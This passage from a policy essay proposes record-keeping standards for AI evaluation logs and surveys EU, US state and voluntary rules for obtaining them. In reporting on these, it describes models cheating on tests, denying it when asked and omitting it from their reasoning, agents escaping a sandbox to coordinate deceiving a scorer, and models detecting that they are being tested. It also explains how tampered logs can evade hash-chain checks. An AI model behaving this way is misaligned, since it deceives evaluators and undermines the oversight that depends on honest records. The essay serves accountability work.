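Cheating can change a score substantially. With the ordinary prompt, the models that Kouremetis tested passed an average of 41.5 percent of tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. He contrasts this with NIST's earlier finding of cheating in 0.3 percent of its Cybench logs. The two studies used different models and methods, so they don't show that cheating has increased that much, but testers still need to check for it even when an earlier study found little.

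An outsider checking for cheating needs the record of what the model did, because the model's own account is unreliable. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked afterward, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either.

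Software can help search long transcripts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems: hidden tests, an AI judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. NIST gives several AI reviewers the intended solution, combines their judgments, and keeps the labels from human review for reuse. It warns that its system may still miss some cheating, and UK AISI calls its own rates lower bounds.

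SHORTFL should therefore have a third value for unchecked runs. An N would then mean that a person or a program had checked the run and found nothing, and the metadata file could record which of the two did the check.

### Where the comparison with drug trials fails

Transcripts are harder to tabulate than blood pressure readings. A nurse reads one number from a monitor, but an agent may take hundreds of steps in no planned order, and anyone who divides them into events has to decide which steps matter. In this respect, a transcript is more like the case narratives in FDA's antidepressant review. It also covers only the attempt the model made. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate cannot show how many more tasks a model would solve if engineers put more work into adapting the model.

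Runs may not be separate in the way patients are. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a sandbox that was supposed to be offline. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A table with one row per run would count these as separate attempts, even though the agents had shared what they found. The events table would need a way to link a message to several runs.

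The measuring instrument can also change. A blood pressure monitor works much the same way from one month to the next, but a company can update or withdraw the AI model that a tester uses as a judge. Careful records do not solve this. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) fixed its plan in advance, logged every call to the AI models it used as observers, and kept checksums of all files. The records had no defects, but the observers still failed the reliability test it had set. A tester should at least save the judge's exact replies, along with some answers that people have graded, so that anyone who has to use a different judge can compare it with the original.

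Test tasks also become less useful over time, whereas a systolic pressure of 138 means the same thing as it did 20 years ago. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* describes a popular test of toxic language that by 2023 could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, though people still used it after 2024. Questions about facts can also become outdated, so that a correct answer gets no credit. The record therefore needs the version of each task and its answer key. Even if both records are complete, an old score may be impossible to compare with a new one.

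The model may also detect that it is being tested. AI testers have no dependable equivalent of blinding in drug trials, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. A tester can flag runs in which the model wrote that it was probably in a test, but the other runs would still be in doubt because models do not write down everything that affects their behavior.

AI testers have an advantage over FDA because they can often run a test again. FDA cannot ask patient 103 to repeat week 8, but a tester with access to the model can repeat all 40 runs of NET10 and may not need to trust the developer's records. This is a strong argument against making the records too elaborate. But rerunning works only while the same model, safeguards and tools are available, and chance limits what a small rerun can show. If each run had an independent 30 percent chance of success, 40 new runs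 would usually produce 7 to 18 successes, or 18 to 45 percent, so a rerun that gave 40 percent would not show that the developer had made a mistake. Rerunning is best for checking whether a result holds up. Testers still need the original records to find out how the developer got the result, including how it counted crashes.

### What to fix now and what to leave open

A standard should first require a record of whatever nobody can reconstruct later: the list of planned runs, the exact model and safeguards, the prompts and settings, and the unedited transcripts. It should also define a short list of ways a run can end and require an explicit entry for anything unknown. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner et al.) follows this last rule by not letting a missing setting silently become a default value. With these records, an outsider can apply a new definition of cheating to an old test.

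The definitions themselves, the choice of scorer and the categories of agent behavior should stay flexible for now. A fixed list of shortcuts written in 2025, for example, would probably not have included a secret bulletin board. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". A best practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes tests of agents because they raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes.

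With a flexible format, each developer may put its most important information in its own fields, as sponsors sometimes do with supplemental datasets. The test that Batzner and colleagues used for new fields is a reasonable guard against this. They accepted a field if an existing format or publication already reported it, most contributors thought it was necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and others could be expected to supply it. They put other fields in a section for additional details or left them out.

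FDA's standards grew in a similar way. The agency's conformance guide had no entry for the subject visits domain, which covers missed visits, until October 2023, more than nine years after the first edition. AI testers could also start with a small standard, but they should ask for a list of missed runs much sooner.

### Checking for missing runs

All the calculations for NET10 assume that the developer ran the test 40 times. If it made 60 runs and deleted 20 failures, the model's true success rate was 20 percent. If it instead deleted 20 successes to make the model look safer, the rate was 53 percent. The 40 remaining records could be accurate in either case.

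Registration makes this harder to hide. Before the test, the developer would give an outside body the list of 40 run identifiers, the model version and the planned calculation. An outsider could then see that N07-3 was missing and ask why. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* went further. Its software made a log entry before and after each call to a model, so that a failed call left a trace, and it would resume an interrupted test only if the log so far matched the start of the plan.

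A registered plan does not stop a developer from running the whole test privately first and registering only when it knows what to expect. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on AI memory that accounts for every planned test question, concedes that a dishonest tester could still select favorable results outside the harness.

Tamper-evident logs can reveal later changes to a record, but not actions that the harness never logged. In a hash chain, each entry includes a checksum calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's checksum. If someone later alters an entry, the checksums no longer match. If the tester gives the final checksum to an outsider, nobody can rebuild the chain unnoticed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that the chain can't reveal omissions. An action that was never logged changes neither the entries nor their checksums, so both still pass.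 *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such logging system, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

*Hearsay* (2026) tested the weakness. The researchers added a hash chain to a harness called aider, then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check. A log kept outside the harness revealed every falsification, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*.

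Records can also be incomplete by accident. The unmodified release of another harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of the records for 19 of 28 runs of one company's model. Of 365 records that the researchers had not altered, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. In NET10, a missing tool call could be the one in which the model opened the configuration file.

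The best check is therefore a second record that the tester does not control, such as a count of sessions from the service that runs the model. If that service counted 44 sessions for NET10, the outsider would ask about the other four. The developer might have repeated the four crashed runs and forgotten to say so, or it might have dropped four unfavorable results. The transcripts would show which happened. But a developer that tests its own model usually runs that service too, so it controls both counts unless an outsider can inspect its systems.

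## Who can obtain AI developers' evaluation logs

An outsider can look for missing runs only if the developer shares its records or can be compelled to. As of December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the strongest legal power to demand these records. California and New York ask developers for summaries. The government testing institutes in the United States and Britain depend on developers' voluntary cooperation and mainly get access to models.

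Access to a model does not necessarily include access to the developer's test records. An institute that runs NET10 on a developer's model will have 40 transcripts of its own to analyze however it likes, but it can't tell whether the developer ran the test 60 times and deleted 20 runs.

| Regime | What the developer provides | Who receives it | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documentation, any other information needed to assess compliance, and access to the model | European Commission and experts it appoints | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
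| EU code of practice | All relevant test results and at least five sample outputs per evaluation | The Commission's AI Office | The code is optional, but the developer must show that it complies with the act in some other way |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Summaries | The public, and a state office for risks from internal use | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
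| US and UK testing institutes | Access to models, often before release | Government testers | Participation is voluntary |
| White House accord | Access for an external auditor, on terms not yet public | The auditor and a committee of the company's board | No legal penalty |

### The EU's power to demand records

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. The European Commission can use it to ask a developer for the documentation that the act requires, or for "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. The article doesn't mention evaluation logs, but that phrase seems broad enough to include them. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines.

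The Commission's AI Office can test the model itself, under the European Commission's *Article 92*, if the answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines for developers that refuse information or access, or that supply incomplete or misleading information. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If NET10's developer handed over only 40 runs when asked for all 60, it would risk the same maximum fine as if it had handed over none.

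The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the practical details on 20 July. The Commission can request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that run it. It can request every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and more. This could include access to the systems that count sessions, so the Commission might be able to check for missing runs, which most outsiders cannot do.

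The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could rule out some of the most experienced testers, because testing an unreleased model usually requires an agreement with its developer.

The regulation has no equivalent of SDTM because it sets no layout for evaluation data. It does set a format for a developer's written reply to preliminary findings, which must be in at least 12-point type and no longer than 50 pages. If a file is unusable and the sender doesn't fix it when given the chance, the Commission will treat it as not received. FDA's automatic rejection is similar, but its software also checks that particular datasets are present. A readable PDF of 40 transcripts would probably satisfy the EU rule,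 but an analyst would have to turn it into a table before recomputing anything.

### Five samples from each evaluation

Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where "GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI. The code's safety chapter is more specific than the act about test records. A developer that signs up must send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report includes all evaluation results relevant to those risks and explains how the developer ran and scored the tests and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities.

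The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a test like NET10, a sample could be the transcript of one run. Five transcripts would show the AI Office what the test is like, but they could not confirm the developer's score of 30 percent, since five runs can only produce multiples of 20 percent. They would also probably miss the most important problem, which is that the model took an unintended shortcut in two of the 40 runs. Five randomly chosen runs have a 76 percent chance of including neither.

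The code has two remedies for this. The developer must add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, which could cover the shortcuts if the developer has noticed them and considers them material. The AI Office can also ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples. The code doesn't define that number, but for NET10 the office could reasonably ask for all 40.

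A late request from the AI Office for more samples might also fail because the developer no longer has the transcripts. Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but that rule doesn't mention transcripts, so a developer could delete them after a year.

The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others can get consistent results from the same inputs, code and conditions. A developer can show this by securely giving the AI Office enough of its data and code. But it can also use other methods, such as peer review or public tools, so the requirement doesn't guarantee that the office will get the logs.

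The AI Office sees the report with only the redactions that national security law requires. Developers publish a summary for the public only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also give the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of risks from using models inside the company, as CalMatters explains. Neither requirement covers the underlying test records. Legislators softened the bill in several ways, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

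New York came closer to requiring test records. An earlier version of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Legislature, required developers to record information on "the specific tests and test results" they used to assess a model, and to keep it for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The act still included this requirement when the governor signed it in December 2025, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

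The governor had already agreed with legislators to revise the act, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they bring New York into line with California. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the original article with one that has no duty to keep test records. Large developers must instead publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If they black out part of a published document, they must keep the full version for five years. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that the final act also leaves out the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

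The loss of the duty to keep test records could make the rest of the act harder to enforce. The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose NET10's developer deleted 20 successful attacks and published a score of 30 percent instead of the true 53 percent. The state's attorney general might have a good case, but proving it would require the deleted runs, which the act doesn't require developers to keep.

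New York could still ask developers for more without a new law. The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. It also charges large developers for running the system, much as drug companies' fees help pay for the FDA's reviews.

### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

The US government has agreements to test models from five developers. Its testing center, CAISI, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased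 models. Developers often give the center versions with weaker safeguards or none. The announcement mentions "information-sharing" but doesn't say whether developers hand over logs of their own tests.

The center's findings may not reach anyone outside government. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department. But officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Outside researchers who relied on the center's published reports, such as the one on cheating in Cybench, now have less information.

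A separate federal framework covers tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House had completed it by early August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not see what requests for records it contains, if any.

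Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release when developers agree. For a time, the Trump administration asked American companies not to share unreleased models with the institute. The administration had dropped that request by October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. A voluntary arrangement can therefore stop working even when both the tester and the developer want to continue.

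External auditors may soon be another route to these logs. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to have an independent external auditor assess whether their internal controls work. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

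The six companies must hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The published deadlines also do not mention evaluation records. An auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for testing models and never recompute any scores, so how much an audit can verify depends largely on what the contract lets the auditor see.

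### What different kinds of access have revealed

A tester can learn a lot from access to a model. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran its own tests, so it had the results of each run and could work out how much its estimate depended on how it treated cheating. But to recheck a score that OpenAI had calculated itself, METR would have needed OpenAI's records.

NIST discovered the difference in internet access by reading SWE-bench Verified transcripts that other testers had posted. Posted transcripts are still weak evidence of a complete test, because readers see only the runs that the tester chose to post.

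### Objections to sharing logs

Developers have some good reasons not to publish everything. For most of these, someone has already put at least a partial answer into practice:

| Objection | Reply | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts may contain instructions for making weapons or attacking computers | Let cleared reviewers read them in a secure facility | CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings |
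| Logs may reveal trade secrets | Bind reviewers to confidentiality | EU rules require this of the Commission's experts |
| Some tests use real people's conversations | Replace names with codes and remove identifying details | Drug trials use patient codes |
| Published test items could end up in training data | Keep the items private, limit access or publish later | Gray Swan keeps its items private |
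| The logs are too large to review | Send a sample first and more on request | The EU code works this way |

**Hazardous content** is the most serious objection to releasing logs from a test like NET10. A successful transcript might include working code for breaking into a network, and a biology test could produce more dangerous material. But an outsider needs only the scored table to calculate all four of NET10's results, which range from 30 to 40 percent. The developer could black out the dangerous text in the events table and leave the run numbers, event numbers, tool names, errors and scores, so that anyone could still count the runs and recompute the averages.

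This kind of redaction hides the evidence for some of the judgments. A reader could see that event 31 of run N05-1 was a tool call, but could not confirm that the model had opened a misplaced configuration file. A few cleared reviewers would have to read the full transcripts, or a random sample of them, and report whether the flags were right. New York's amended act provides a modest safeguard by requiring developers to describe and justify their redactions, but it doesn't require them to preserve scores or run counts.

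**Trade secrets** are a weaker reason for keeping records from a regulator than for keeping them from the public. Transcripts can reveal a developer's private instructions to its model or the design of its scaffold, and a competitor could use the model's answers to train its own. The FDA handles a similar problem with drug companies by reading all of their data and publishing little of it.

In cases that may lead to a fine, EU rules let the Commission make a company justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version without the secret parts. The Commission can also let a small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts read the unredacted file, if necessary only at the Commission's premises. This resembles a secure review room, but the people admitted work for the company under investigation, and independent researchers have no right to enter.

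**Leaked test items** can be a problem for both developers and government testers. Publishing a developer's questions may spoil them, and a developer can record any secret questions that a government tester sends through its service. The European Commission can therefore require a developer to switch off any logging that would track the Commission's tests. This protects the questions but removes the independent count of sessions that would reveal missing runs. If a developer later disputed the Commission's result, only the Commission would have a record of the test. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking the developer to keep a count of sessions and delete their contents.

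The volume of the logs is a real burden but a poor reason to refuse access. Inspect logs can reach several gigabytes, and the FDA already accepts datasets larger than five gigabytes. A regulator also doesn't have to read everything. NET10's runs table has 40 short rows, and a reviewer can use it to decide which transcripts to request. The EU code starts with random samples but doesn't require a row for every run, which makes it harder for the AI Office to choose what to read next.

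**Privacy** matters less for NET10, whose networks are invented, than for a test built from users' conversations. Removing names from those conversations might not be enough, because the details people share can still identify them. A developer could share the scores and keep the conversations in a secure facility.

### Ways to get a common format

Even with access, an outsider would get files in a different format from each developer. There are at least four ways to make the formats more alike.

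Voluntary adoption is the easiest route, and projects such as Every Eval Ever have shown that it can produce a workable format quickly. It has been less successful at producing complete records, since nearly all the results that Reuel and colleagues examined lacked at least one basic setting. Drug sponsors were also slow to adopt SDTM while it was voluntary.

A government institute could also make the format a condition of its access agreements. CAISI has already renegotiated two of them, and NIST says the agreements are flexible enough to respond to new developments. CAISI could ask for a runs table and a list of planned runs along with each model, without a new law. The six companies in the White House accord could write the same request into their auditors' contracts. However, a developer can decline to sign, and a company that hires its own auditor has some influence over what the auditor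 asks for.

Procurement would give governments more leverage. An agency that buys AI services could refuse any product that comes without a standard set of test records. FDA has similar leverage over drug companies, but it can keep a drug off the whole US market, while an agency can withhold only its own business. The rule would have little effect on a developer with few government customers.

A binding rule would also cover reluctant developers, but the EU, California and New York laws described here do not yet include one on the format of evaluation logs. The Commission can issue technical specifications for how developers send and sign documents, a narrower power than FDA's authority over the format of drug applications under section 745A(a). It may still be able to get much of the same effect through its requests for information. Each request must specify what the developer should provide,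 so the Commission could ask every developer for the same table with the same columns.

New York's act offers an indirect route because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national and international standards. If a standards body published a format for evaluation logs, each developer would have to address such standards in its framework, and the state could penalize a developer that didn't do what it promised there.

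So far, government institutes have concentrated on how to run tests and report the results. NIST has published guidance on benchmark evaluations. The international network's best practice document leaves out agents, whose logs are the hardest to standardize. Inspect, a software tool from UK AISI, is the closest thing to a government-backed log format, but it is not a formal standard. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* argued that the public should not have to accept AI systems on faith in institutions alone, without verifiable evidence.

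If a government requires a format, it could probably give less notice than FDA did. Drug sponsors had at least 24 months, and trials already under way were exempt, because a sponsor cannot easily change how it collects data partway through a study that lasts years. An AI developer can often repeat a test in days, and the common harnesses already record most of the necessary fields. Six or twelve months might be enough for a short list of required fields, with more time for agents' events. The rule should require developers to keep raw transcripts from the first day, so that they can convert them to the new format later.
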